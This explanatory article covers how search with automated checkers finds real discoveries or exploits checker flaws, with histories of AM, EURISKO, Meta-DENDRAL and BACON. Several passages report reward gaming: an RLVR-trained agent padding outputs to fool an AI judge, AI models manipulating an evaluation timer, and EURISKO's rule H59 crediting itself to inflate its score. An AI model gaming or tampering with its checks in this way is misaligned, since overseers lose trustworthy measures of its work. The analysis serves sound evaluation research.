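# When search guided by automatic checkers makes real discoveries and when it exploits the checker's flaws

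## How search with a checker works and how the check can fail

Search with a checker means proposing many candidates and keeping those that pass a test. The candidates come from a generator, which may be a program that makes random changes, a language model that writes code, or a catalogue of molecules. A checker, which much of the literature calls a verifier or an evaluator, then accepts, rejects or scores each one. It may be a formula, a simulator, a suite of software tests, a proof-checking program, a laboratory instrument or a person. Researchers have built such systems since the 1970s for mathematics, electronics, chemistry and software, among other fields. The method requires a way to recognise good candidates but no theory of where they lie. This reliance on the checker is also its weakness, since a candidate may pass because the check has a flaw rather than because the candidate meets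 the goal.

### The generate-and-test loop

A small problem about graphs shows how the loop works. A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some of them. The task is to join 50 points with as many edges as possible without forming a triangle or a ring of four edges. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard approach. The search starts with a random graph and adds or removes an edge. It scores the result by counting the edges and subtracting a penalty for each triangle or ring of four. It keeps the change if the score rises, undoes it if not, and repeats until no change raises the score. The generator here is the random edit, and the checker is a few lines of code that compute the score.

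The same paper tests AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that applies this loop to programs, in this case ones that build or search for graphs. A language model rewrites the better-scoring programs, and a fixed evaluator runs each new version and scores its output. The loop does not depend on the subject. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, a 2026 paper that also uses AlphaEvolve, gives the example of a program that proposes the centres of circles. The checker rejects malformed output, computes the radius and returns it as the score. According to that paper, the mathematician still has to design a score that reflects the intended mathematics, interpret the constructions as conjectures, and prove the general statement. A graph that passes the check proves that such a graph exists, but not that it is the best possible.

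In these searches, the generator is a language model that stays fixed, although it works from better examples as the search proceeds. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses the checker's verdicts to adjust the model's parameters, making outputs the checker accepts more likely. The difference matters most when the checker is faulty. After a search with a fixed generator, whoever finds the flaw can repair the checker and rescore the candidates. Training, however, can teach the model to exploit the flaw, as when an agent in experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a test suite for AI agents, learned to pad its outputs with code that led an AI judge to accept them wrongly.

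### Three tests of a discovery

A genuine discovery has to be valid, new and useful to people in the field. Testing validity requires a second, independent check that the search was not run against and that does not share the first one's flaws. Independence comes in degrees, as *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) points out, and a claim needs more of it when a laboratory will spend money on it. To test novelty, researchers compare the result with the literature and, if a language model produced it, with whatever sources of its training are accessible. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts this comparison first in judging any machine-made hypothesis. Usefulness is for the people who would use the result to judge.

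In practice, an answer can pass a checker and still be wrong, address the wrong question or repeat known work. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind agent on 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The agent's built-in checker, which reads proofs in ordinary language, accepted 212 answers. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but 50 of the 63 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Of the other 13, eight already had solutions in the literature and five seemed new, though three of those were only partial answers. The team's experts thought none of the five worth a research paper on its own.

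Problem 397 in that database is the clearest example of a valid result that was not new. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof, and a second AI system translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The problem turned out to be an exercise from the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. No proof checker could have caught this, because the proof was correct. Feng and colleagues report that their experts spent more effort searching the literature than checking correctness, and that the count of new solutions fell from nine to five in the process. The known solutions were still useful because the database's keeper could stop listing those problems as open.

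In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) asked whether crystals that Google researchers had predicted by computer were credible, novel and useful, and found failures on each test. One predicted fluoride was unlike anything known, but it contained loose fluorine molecules and probably could not exist at ordinary pressure. A predicted arsenate was plausible but almost identical to a known phosphate. About 18,000 entries contained radioactive elements, such as actinium, that do not occur naturally in usable amounts. Cheetham and Seshadri judged a small sample and did not try to make the compounds, so their evidence is stronger on novelty than on whether a given crystal could exist.

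### Four ways a check fails, and a fifth source of error

A post office might search for a program to plan its delivery routes, using a checker that scores each plan by the distance driven.

- A specification error means that the checker correctly tests the wrong thing. The shortest plan gives one driver a fifteen-hour day, because nobody put working hours into the score.
- A coverage gap means that the checker tests the right thing on too few cases. It tries each plan on ten weekday maps, and the winner breaks down on the first Saturday, when a market closes the main street.
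- An implementation bug means that the checker's code does not do what its designer intended. Very long distances overflow the memory set aside for them and come out negative, so the longest route ranks as the shortest.
- Tampering means that the candidate changes the checker, its data or its records. The route program overwrites the table of distances with zeros before the checker reads it.

All four let through exploits, which are candidates that score well because of the flaw rather than because they meet the goal. Calling a candidate an exploit doesn't imply intent, since a random edit can produce one just as a language model can.

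Each kind of flaw occurs in real searches. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, a 2026 paper on algebraic geometry, reports that most of the work went into removing specification errors by revising the score until it matched the mathematical goal. Georgiev and colleagues encountered coverage gaps when their checker tested a condition only at separate points, although it had to hold everywhere. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) looks for implementation bugs in the checkers used for training, such as code that ignores the values an AI system passes to a software tool. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites cases of tampering in which the evaluation group METR found AI models manipulating the timer that measured their performance.

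Machine-learning researchers call most of these failures reward hacking, but they classify them in different ways. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed scores from poorly contained environments and describes the boundary between them as fuzzy. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) counts exploiting a bug in the scoring code as tampering. The fourfold division is useful in practice because each kind of failure needs a different repair. A specification error requires restating the goal, which extra tests cannot do. A coverage gap requires more tests, a bug requires a correction to the checker's code, and tampering requires a checker that the candidate cannot reach.

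Sometimes the check is sound but people read too much into the result. For example, "open" in the Erdős database means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. Readers on social media thought it meant that nobody had ever solved the problem, and for a while they celebrated GPT-5.2 Pro for "solving" problem 333, even though Feng and colleagues had already found a published solution.

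### Why most accepted results can be wrong

When correct candidates are rare, a checker with a very low error rate can still accept mostly wrong ones. Suppose a search generates 1,000,000 candidates, of which 10 are correct, and the checker accepts all 10. If its false positive rate, the share of wrong candidates it accepts, is 0.1%, it also accepts about 1,000 wrong ones. Only about 1% of the roughly 1,010 accepted candidates are correct.

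Before any check, the odds that a candidate is correct are about 1 to 100,000. A check multiplies those odds by the rate at which it accepts correct candidates divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Here that is 1 divided by 0.001, or 1,000, so the odds after the check are about 1 to 100. If a second checker also accepts all the correct candidates, has a false positive rate of 1% and makes its errors independently of the first, it multiplies the odds by another 100. About 10 wrong results then remain alongside the 10 correct ones, and the correct share rises to half. A second checker with the same flaws as the first would accept the same 1,000 wrong candidates, so the odds would not improve.

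Nor does it help to draw more candidates. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability that a system submits a correct answer if it draws N independent samples and picks at random among those the checker accepts:

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the probability that the checker accepts a sample, and a is the probability that a sample is both accepted and correct. The second factor is the chance that the checker has accepted at least one sample, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor does not depend on N. With the numbers above it is about 0.0099, so the chance of a correct submission is 0.6% after 1,000 samples and 1% after either 10,000 or a billion.

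Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this ceiling in code. They let language models retry short programming tasks until a program passed the standard tests, then ran the accepted programs on a much fuller set. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the fuller tests more often, and in many cases a weak model with unlimited retries could not match a strong model's single attempt. When the researchers penalized each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A checker without false positives has no such ceiling, and they count proof checkers as such. A false negative, a correct candidate that the checker rejects, usually just means that the search needs more samples.

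Accepted answers are most likely to be wrong on hard problems, because correct candidates are rarer there while the checker still accepts some wrong ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) sorted mathematics questions by how many attempts a model needed before the checker accepted an answer, then had human experts regrade the accepted answers. The share of false positives rose with the number of attempts.

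A second checker's value depends largely on whether its errors are independent of the first's. Chemists have tested this in drug discovery, where they use docking programs to score how well billions of molecules should fit a protein. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) rescored top-ranked molecules with methods that make different approximations. According to Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), the researchers then made and tested 128 high scorers aimed at a bacterial enzyme. None of the 39 that one rescoring method had flagged as suspect was active, while 51 of the other 89 were. Dropping the flagged molecules would have raised the hit rate from 40% to 57% without losing an active one. Another rescoring method did worse on the same molecules, catching at most 24 of the 39 and wrongly flagging 9 active ones.

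AI judges provide much less independence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families label the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the judges carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. The figures depend on the task and the models, but unanimous agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence than it looks.

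### Why optimising the score makes matters worse

The arithmetic so far assumes that candidates are drawn at random and that the false positive rate is constant. Neither assumption holds when the search is guided towards high scores.

Luck alone can make a search appear to find improvements. If sixteen candidates are each right 70% of the time and each takes its own test of 16 questions, their scores will typically vary by about 11 points either side of 70%, and the best will score about 90%. Choosing the top scorer then appears to gain 20 points, although it is no more accurate than the others. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored better. With 16 test questions, reused in every round, the final score exceeded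 accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

A larger test reduces random errors but not systematic ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a scoring model that is accurate on average but badly wrong at one end of its range. The optimiser picks an option at that end, where the model predicts an outcome close to the best attainable but the true outcome is zero. A low average error therefore gives little assurance about the option a search selects, because the search favours high-scoring options over typical ones.

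How much a checker's flaws matter depends on which candidates rank highest. Iyengar shows that a system which always submits the highest scorer ends up, with enough samples, only as reliable as the checker is at the very top of its range, which can be better or worse than the checker's overall reliability. Both outcomes have occurred in docking. Molecules that rank highly because of a flaw in the scoring are rare, but Practical Fragments notes that they can take up a growing share of the top hits as libraries expand. Yet a larger search can still help even when the score is imperfect. In *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), the proportion of molecules that worked in the laboratory doubled when the search covered 1.7 billion molecules instead of 99 million.

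Feedback is the larger worry, because in an evolutionary search the accepted candidates become the parents of the next round, so a single exploit gets copied and refined. A false positive rate of 0.1%, measured on random candidates, is a poor guide to the population a few hundred rounds later, which may consist largely of that exploit's descendants. If a second checker is put inside the loop, the search will start to favour candidates that wrongly pass both checks. The checkers' errors are then no longer independent, and the even odds of the worked example no longer hold. A recheck therefore has to stay outside the loop. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and the current version on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias from the reported gain, although any single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

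## AM and EURISKO, programs that judged their own discoveries, 1976 to 1987

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, one of the earliest discovery programs, at Stanford University for a 1976 thesis on mathematical discovery. The program defined new concepts, looked for patterns among them and scored them for interest by rules that Lenat had supplied. No separate test confirmed what it found. Some programs of the same period worked from laboratory data, such as chemists' mass spectra, but AM had no such data to check its results against. The only other judge was Lenat, who watched the runs and wrote up the results.

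### How AM worked

According to Lenat (1979), *AM article for AI Handbook*, AM started with 115 concepts, mostly from elementary set theory, such as union and equality. Each concept was a record with 25 slots for definitions, examples, generalisations, conjectures and so on, and most slots started empty. About 250 heuristics, or "if–then" rules of thumb, governed how AM filled them. One rule was that if a concept has very few examples, AM should try to generalise it.

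AM kept an agenda, a list of tasks such as "fill in examples of primes". A heuristic that proposed a task had to attach a reason with a number. AM combined the numbers into a priority, took the task at the top of the list and ran the heuristics that applied to it. It gave more time and memory to tasks with better reasons. Carrying out a task could fill a slot, create a concept or add further tasks. Each concept also had a score called its worth, which for prime numbers was 800 out of 1,000.

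AM used largely the same set of rules to generate ideas and to check them. It relied on its heuristics to judge what was interesting. It had no notion of proof, so it tested whether conjectures were true by trying them on examples, especially extreme ones. A false conjecture that held for every example AM tried would have passed.

### From equal lists to Goldbach's conjecture

AM's route to arithmetic began with a test of whether two collections, stored as lists, are equal. AM ran the test on random pairs of objects, and hardly any passed. According to one heuristic, a test that fails ten times as often as it succeeds may be less interesting than a weaker version. AM therefore created several looser tests, including one that accepted any two lists of the same length.

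The next step turned length into number. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, explains it from a close study and partial rebuilding of the program. A heuristic called CANONIZE took two tests, one looser than the other, and constructed a function f that links them:

same-length(x, y) if and only if equal(f(x), f(y))

The function replaces every element of a list with the symbol T, so lists of the same length become equal. For example, (a, b, c) and (7, 8, 9) both become (T, T, T). AM now had a concept covering all the lists made only of T's, which Lenat named "Numbers".

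AM then applied its existing operations to these lists. It derived addition by analogy with the union of sets, and multiplication as a repeated substitution. It later reached multiplication in three other ways and found that adding a number to itself is the same as doubling it.

A heuristic that recommends looking at the inverse of an interesting operation led AM from multiplication to divisors. In a transcript that Lenat printed, AM listed the divisors of various numbers, then collected the numbers with very few, because another heuristic favours extreme cases. No number had zero divisors and only the number 1 had one. AM found 24 numbers with exactly two divisors and 11 with exactly three. All 11 were perfect squares, and their square roots all seemed to have exactly two divisors. The program calculated that this was unlikely to be a coincidence and raised the scores of the concepts involved.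 The user then told AM to rename "Numbers-with-2-divisors" as "Primes".

AM arrived at two famous conjectures by breaking numbers into parts. After splitting numbers into factors, it proposed that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, which mathematicians had proved long before. The same heuristics, applied to addition, split numbers into sums, and AM then proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

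Lenat's naming mattered more at some steps than at others. "Exactly two divisors" already defines the primes, so naming them added no mathematics, although it told readers that the concept was important. For numbers, AM had produced a set of lists with a useful property, and Haase argues that Lenat supplied the link to the general idea of number when he named them. A person also had to recognise Goldbach's conjecture as famous, since AM had no access to the literature. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) acknowledged that good names matter a great deal psychologically and that his programs often needed a human to provide them.

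However, Lenat states in *Evaluating AM* (1978), a chapter of his thesis that survives in a file of that date, that all the reported discoveries came from unguided runs. A user who already knew what to look for could have made AM two or three times faster by guiding it.

### What else AM produced

In the same chapter, Lenat counted about 200 new concepts. He judged about 130 acceptable, in the sense that a mathematician might have considered them, and about two dozen of those significant. The remaining sixty or seventy were, in his words, "real losers". One of them, Insert-o-Equal, tests whether its first two inputs are equal and then inserts the answer, "true" or "false", into the third. Another, made by composing the operation Compose with itself and then doing the same to the result, needs five operations as inputs and has almost no use. In a passage that he disabled in the file so that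 it would not print, Lenat counted two moments of insight and about twenty times as many of "stupid misdirection".

His shorter accounts credited AM with more discoveries than his thesis did. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, a 1977 summary, says AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour. The 1979 article mentions about 300 new concepts, half of them well known in mathematics. The thesis has two dozen significant concepts, including the well-known ones. He alone did the counting, and the gap may be partly due to different runs or a looser standard.

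Lenat credited AM with two ideas that were new to him. The first concerned numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. AM found a regularity in their prime factors, and Lenat developed the theory by hand. He later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had published the same definition and regularity in 1915, although their results overlapped only in part. The second, a result Lenat called "cute", applied Goldbach's conjecture to geometry. Any angle up to 180 degrees lies within one degree of the sum of two angles from the set containing 0 degrees, 1 degree and every prime number of degrees up to 180.

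AM's scores mostly agreed with Lenat's verdicts. The losers ended with far lower worth than the winners in all but two cases, and AM had spent about half as many tasks on each loser as on each winner. This is weak evidence that the scores measured mathematical value, because Lenat had both graded the concepts and written the scoring rules. He recognized the problem, and wrote that an idea should count as new only if the program's author had not known it, since the author's heuristics might unconsciously encode a path to what he knew. But the scores did not simply copy Lenat's taste, because in another disabled passage he recalls being unhappy that AM spent time on numbers with many divisors and on Goldbach's conjecture, the sources of both new ideas.

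AM's progress then stopped. It never mastered remainders, greatest common divisors or exponentiation, or came close to fractions. Lenat blamed the fixed set of heuristics, which became less useful as AM moved further from the concepts he had written them for.

### The dispute over why AM worked

Other researchers found it hard to tell which part of the program had produced its results. In *Your Paper on Heuristics*, a message to Lenat about a draft, Bobrow (1981) complained that the draft contained so much advertising that the results were obscure. In *AM*, a case study of the program, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that much AI research consisted of building large and impressive programs without stating clearly what theory they contained, which left other researchers with no stable base. They found AM's techniques obscure despite its performance.

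Lenat's own chapter supports Ritchie and Hanna on one point. He had wanted to record each heuristic's contribution to the results, but many of the heuristics were combined in large blocks of code, so he could not easily trace them one by one. Ritchie and Hanna's critique explains why readers could not learn from the thesis what had made AM succeed, but it does not identify the cause.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, published in the same 1984 issue, Lenat and Brown attributed much of AM's success to the way it represented concepts. Lenat had already made this argument in *EURISKO* (1983), his paper on AM's successor. AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematical functions. The program for "set of sets", for example, checks that an object is a set and that each of its elements is one too. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout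 gives a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Because many mathematical ideas are short when written in Lisp, small changes to one often produce another. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, it looks "more like a fluke that AM worked".

This theory explains both AM's early success and its stall. As AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, small changes to them produced useful concepts less and less often. The theory does not explain the step to numbers, which came from CANONIZE rather than from a small change to a definition.

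CANONIZE ran only once in AM, and Haase argues that it could not have worked a second time. It recognised only a few ways lists can differ, such as the order of their elements or the addition of an element. Its output was a row of identical T's, which had no internal structure for it to work on again. Lenat had stated the heuristic in general terms, but in AM it served only to get from sets to arithmetic.

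Haase's finding is hard to reconcile with Lenat's policy of excluding any heuristic that could help in only one situation. Lenat wrote in his thesis that such a rule would merely encode a piece of mathematics that AM would then "appear to discover". Haase does not accuse him of planting the result, and a rule can turn out narrower than its author intended. An experiment in the thesis also shows how much depended on this step. When Lenat removed the concept of equality, AM no longer reached numbers, whereas it had several independent routes to multiplication and primes. By 1983 Lenat attached little significance to the discovery of arithmetic. AM had started with the concept of a bag, a collection in which items can repeat, and bags are the natural way to represent the inputs of arithmetic. Haase's finding does not explain why so much followed once AM had numbers.

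Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, pointed out that Lenat had given three different explanations and tested none of them. The first was the heuristics and the second the representation. The third, which he gave with Edward Feigenbaum in 1987, was that such programs stall because they lack common-sense knowledge. Dietterich suggested a fourth, that AM's operations for creating concepts generate a space so dense in interesting mathematics that even a brute-force search would find plenty. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had already run a brute-force search with a set of operators. It found addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms, as well as exponentiation, which AM had missed. Dietterich's list of results does not include primes or Goldbach's conjecture, the most celebrated part of AM's record, so whether brute force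 could produce them remained untested.

Lenat's experiments with the scores fit Dietterich's suggestion. When he gave every concept the same initial worth, AM did noticeably worse but did not collapse. When he made it alternate between the top task and one chosen at random, it slowed only by a factor of about two, but it no longer looked like a rational researcher to a human observer. The ranking seems to have contributed more to AM's appearance of rationality than to its discoveries. But the heuristics still proposed every task on the agenda, so the experiment provides little evidence of what AM could have done without them.

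### EURISKO and the rule that credited itself

Lenat designed EURISKO to discover new heuristics, which he thought AM had no way to do. He turned each heuristic into a concept with its own slots, so that heuristics could examine and alter other heuristics. The first results were terrible. A heuristic's "if" or "then" part could run to more than a page of Lisp, and a random change to so much code nearly always ruined it. Over six years Lenat divided the heuristics among dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Useful new heuristics then began to appear.

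One episode shows EURISKO's internal check working as Lenat intended. A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so another heuristic proposed a more general version. EURISKO made one by replacing an "and" in H12's conditions with an "or". The new version passed a preliminary test of relevance much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It gave each rule only some chance of taking effect, tracked the results, and eventually kept the rule against replacing "and" with "or" and a variant of one of the others.

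The check failed with H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO created. Its worth soon rose to 999, almost the maximum. No automatic test exposed the problem. Lenat monitored the rule closely because he could see no merit in it that would explain such a high score. He found that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, and so received credit for work that other rules had done. This was tampering, because H59 changed the records from which EURISKO calculated its score.

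He found this kind of failure hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules had full access to its code and could also have altered any safeguard he added there. He eventually set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Under a second odd rule, all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. That rule needed no repair because EURISKO happened to delete it among the first.

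EURISKO also searched for ways to speed up Lisp programs, including its own. It could measure running time objectively, but speed was only half of the goal. The search exposed a bug in the version of Lisp it used. Lisp has a quick test, EQ, for whether two inputs are the same object, and a more thorough one, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. Running EQ first made EQUAL faster, which should not have happened, and the maintainers fixed the fault at once. But EURISKO also replaced EQUAL with EQ in places where the two give different answers. Lenat reports that most of those changes were "downright bugs". In mathematics, EURISKO ran for about 500 hours and produced 200 concepts that both the program and a human inspector rated interesting, but no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory.

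### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success had an outside check. In the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a trillion-credit budget. More than 100 pages of rules set what weapons, armour and engines cost and what damage does. Battles require little tactical skill, so the better design usually wins. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. EURISKO then designed fleets, fought them against one another in simulation and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules.

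Lenat's starting fleet had twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that a fleet of about this kind was best. EURISKO's fleets moved steadily away from this design, towards many slow, heavily armoured ships with small missile weapons. The final version had 96 ships, 75 of them of this type. It also included a tiny ship so agile that almost nothing could hit it. EURISKO found the idea for this ship by accident, when a lifeboat outlasted the rest of its fleet in a simulated battle because the enemy could not hit and destroy it.

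Nobody connected with the program had played the game before the national tournament of July 1981. In Lenat's account of a typical battle, an enemy fleet of twenty large ships destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's 96 ships in the first exchange of fire and lost about 5. Four exchanges later, the enemy had no ships left and EURISKO still had over 40. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. Later opponents gave up in the first or second round of combat. In the final, the opponent also surrendered, after Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, the tiny ship could hold the line while the others withdrew for repairs, as many times as necessary.

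The organisers changed the rules for 1982, including a ban on repairs during battle. EURISKO designed a very different fleet, mostly fast ships with no armour, and won again.

These wins are better evidence than anything in AM's record, because the opponents had designed their own fleets and had good reason to look for a weakness or for a mistake in Lenat's version of the rules. However, few of the battles were fought to the end, and the fleet that came second in 1981 was similar though less extreme, so another entrant had reached much of the same design.

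Lenat wrote that EURISKO had found loopholes in the game, not principles of naval design. Under the rules, for example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Such a ship is a valid discovery as a tournament entry, since Lenat's goal was to win under the published rules, but as naval engineering it exploits a specification error, because the rules are a poor model of real damage. The organisers evidently wanted a game that rewarded the kinds of fleets they had anticipated, and they rewrote the rules to get it.

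Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40%. About every twelve hours, he had reviewed the results, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. By his account, the program produced all the innovative designs and identified most of them as important. He identified the rest and caught errors that would have wasted a lot of computing time. He believed neither could have won alone. There was no run without his interventions to compare against, so the 60/40 split is one participant's estimate.

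### The recovered source code

For decades nobody could check these accounts against the programs, because Lenat said he had kept no copies. In November 2023 a programmer known as White_Flame searched for the names of AM's files given in the thesis. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the search found the files in SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Lenat's files there, which included AM, EURISKO and material on Traveller, had been password-protected until his death.

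Another programmer then got EURISKO running again in 2024, "with almost no changes", on a revived version of the Lisp system for which Lenat had written it. *EURISKO*, by seveno4, gives instructions for others to do the same. This shows that the surviving code works, but neither programmer reports trying to reproduce the Traveller fleets, the rise of H59 or AM's path to numbers. Researchers could use AM's code to test directly whether CANONIZE can work more than once. The Traveller results would be harder to reproduce, since they also depended on what Lenat deleted and rewarded each morning. So far, the archive's documents have added more to the record than its programs. They include the thesis chapter with its disabled passages, among them Lenat's count of AM's misdirections.

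## Early programs judged by outside evidence, 1976 to 2009

AM had rated how interesting its own concepts were. From the 1970s on, other researchers built discovery programs whose results had to agree with outside evidence, which could be laboratory measurements, stored examples or the rules of logic. This evidence was good at exposing false results but much less useful for deciding whether a true result was new or worth having.

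### Meta-DENDRAL and the mass spectrometer

A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into electrically charged fragments and records the mass and abundance of each. A chemist who knows which bonds tend to break can work out a molecule's structure from this record, called a spectrum. DENDRAL, a program that a Stanford team began in the 1960s, automated that reasoning with rules supplied by chemists. The team then wrote Meta-DENDRAL to find such rules from the spectra of molecules whose structures were already known.

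The generator proposed rules stating that a bond with certain atoms around it breaks, and that a certain number of hydrogen atoms move from one fragment to the other. The checker compared each rule's predictions with the recorded spectra and gave it a score:

I × (P + U − 2N)

P is the number of spectral peaks the rule explains, U is the number of those that no other rule explains, N is the number of the rule's predictions that fail, and I is the average intensity of the peaks. One rule for a family of steroids explained 21 peaks, including 12 that no other rule explained, and made 3 false predictions. The average intensity was 5.01, so the rule scored 5.01 × (21 + 12 − 2 × 3), or about 135.

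The project's 1980 book, *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Organic Chemistry*, describes two trials on families of compounds that chemists already understood. The program derived five rules from 11 amines. All five were already known, and together they accounted for 84% of the fragments detected. The program derived eight rules from 10 oestrogens. Five matched rules in the literature that nobody had given it, and the other three were chemically plausible.

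The team then turned to ketoandrostanes, steroids with one, two or three ketone groups, for which nobody had published rules. The spectra supported the 26 rules that Meta-DENDRAL produced for these three classes, and the team published them in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1976.

The team tested how much chemistry the rules captured by checking whether they could use a spectrum to pick out the right structure from all the possible structures in its class. For compounds with one ketone group, the rules singled out the right structure in two cases and ranked it anywhere from second place to last place in the others. The rules for compounds with two ketone groups did better. Out of 55 candidates, they ranked the right structure first in three of nine cases and between 3rd and 16th in the rest, even though they explained a smaller share of their spectra (33%, against 42% for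 the one-group rules). The score rewarded rules for explaining peaks, but many of the one-group rules correctly predicted the same peaks for every molecule in the class, so they could not tell the molecules apart.

The program also appears to have derived the rules from the same nine spectra used in the two-group test. The ranking test therefore tested the rules in a different way but not on new molecules, so it falls short of an independent recheck.

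*DENDRAL*, a review by members of the project team (Lindsay and colleagues, 1993), concedes that the programs had little effect on how chemists work and that few chemists had probably heard of them. Experts could solve the smaller problems unaided, and the largest were beyond the programs. The reviewers thought DENDRAL might be more useful for checking chemists' answers, because it listed every structure that fitted the stated evidence. When it checked about a dozen published papers, it often found alternatives that the papers had not mentioned. Further experiments showed that the chemist had been right in all but one of these cases, and in that one he agreed that a few of the alternatives he had overlooked might be correct.

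### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON was a program that looked for numerical laws in tables of measurements. Pat Langley began it in the late 1970s and developed it with Herbert Simon and Gary Bradshaw. Langley and Zytkow (1988) describe its three basic heuristics in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*. BACON defines the ratio of two quantities if they rise together, and their product if one rises as the other falls. If a quantity is nearly constant, BACON proposes that it is always constant. The first two heuristics are the generator and the third is the checker. Each ratio or product becomes a new column in the table, and BACON can apply the same heuristics to it.

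Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit it, P. The search below uses modern figures for the six planets Kepler knew, with D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in Earth years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
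| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.324 | 3.088 | 1.000 |

A planet's distance from the Sun, D, and its orbital period, P, rise together, so BACON defines the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D to get D²/P. Because D²/P rises as D/P falls, BACON multiplies those two terms to get D³/P², which varies by only about 0.3% although Saturn is 25 times as far from the Sun as Mercury. BACON then proposes that D³/P² is constant, which is Kepler's third law.

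David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that most of the work was done before BACON started. Kepler had spent years working out which quantities mattered, they argued, whereas BACON received exactly the ones it needed. Langley and Zytkow's own description supports this. A user gave BACON its variables and the values to try, and their table illustrating Galileo's law of falling bodies contains idealised data. If the user had entered each planet's distance from the Earth, which changes from month to month, BACON would have found no constant.

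Langley and Simon replied in *Scientific Discovery* (1987), written with Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow, that BACON modelled one part of discovery, the step from data to law. Choosing the variables and collecting the data were further problems that other programs might tackle in the same way. Langley and Zytkow add that BACON was a "sufficient" model, meaning that it could reach the same laws as Ohm, Coulomb or Black, though not by the steps those scientists had taken.

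The same few methods also led BACON to forms of the ideal gas law, Snell's law of refraction and Ohm's law. Its authors had therefore not simply written a rule for each answer, which fairly answers the charge that the program did nothing. But they knew every answer in advance and could keep adjusting the program until it produced the right one. Rediscovering a known law shows that a method can find a law, but not how often it would propose a false one on data nobody yet understands.

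BACON did test some of its ideas against data that could have contradicted them. Black's law predicts the final temperature when two substances at different temperatures are brought together. To handle different substances, BACON assigned each a number, which physicists call its specific heat. It chose these numbers to fit experiments in which the first substance was water, so the law was certain to fit those results. The same numbers also fitted experiments with mercury in place of water, where the law could have failed.

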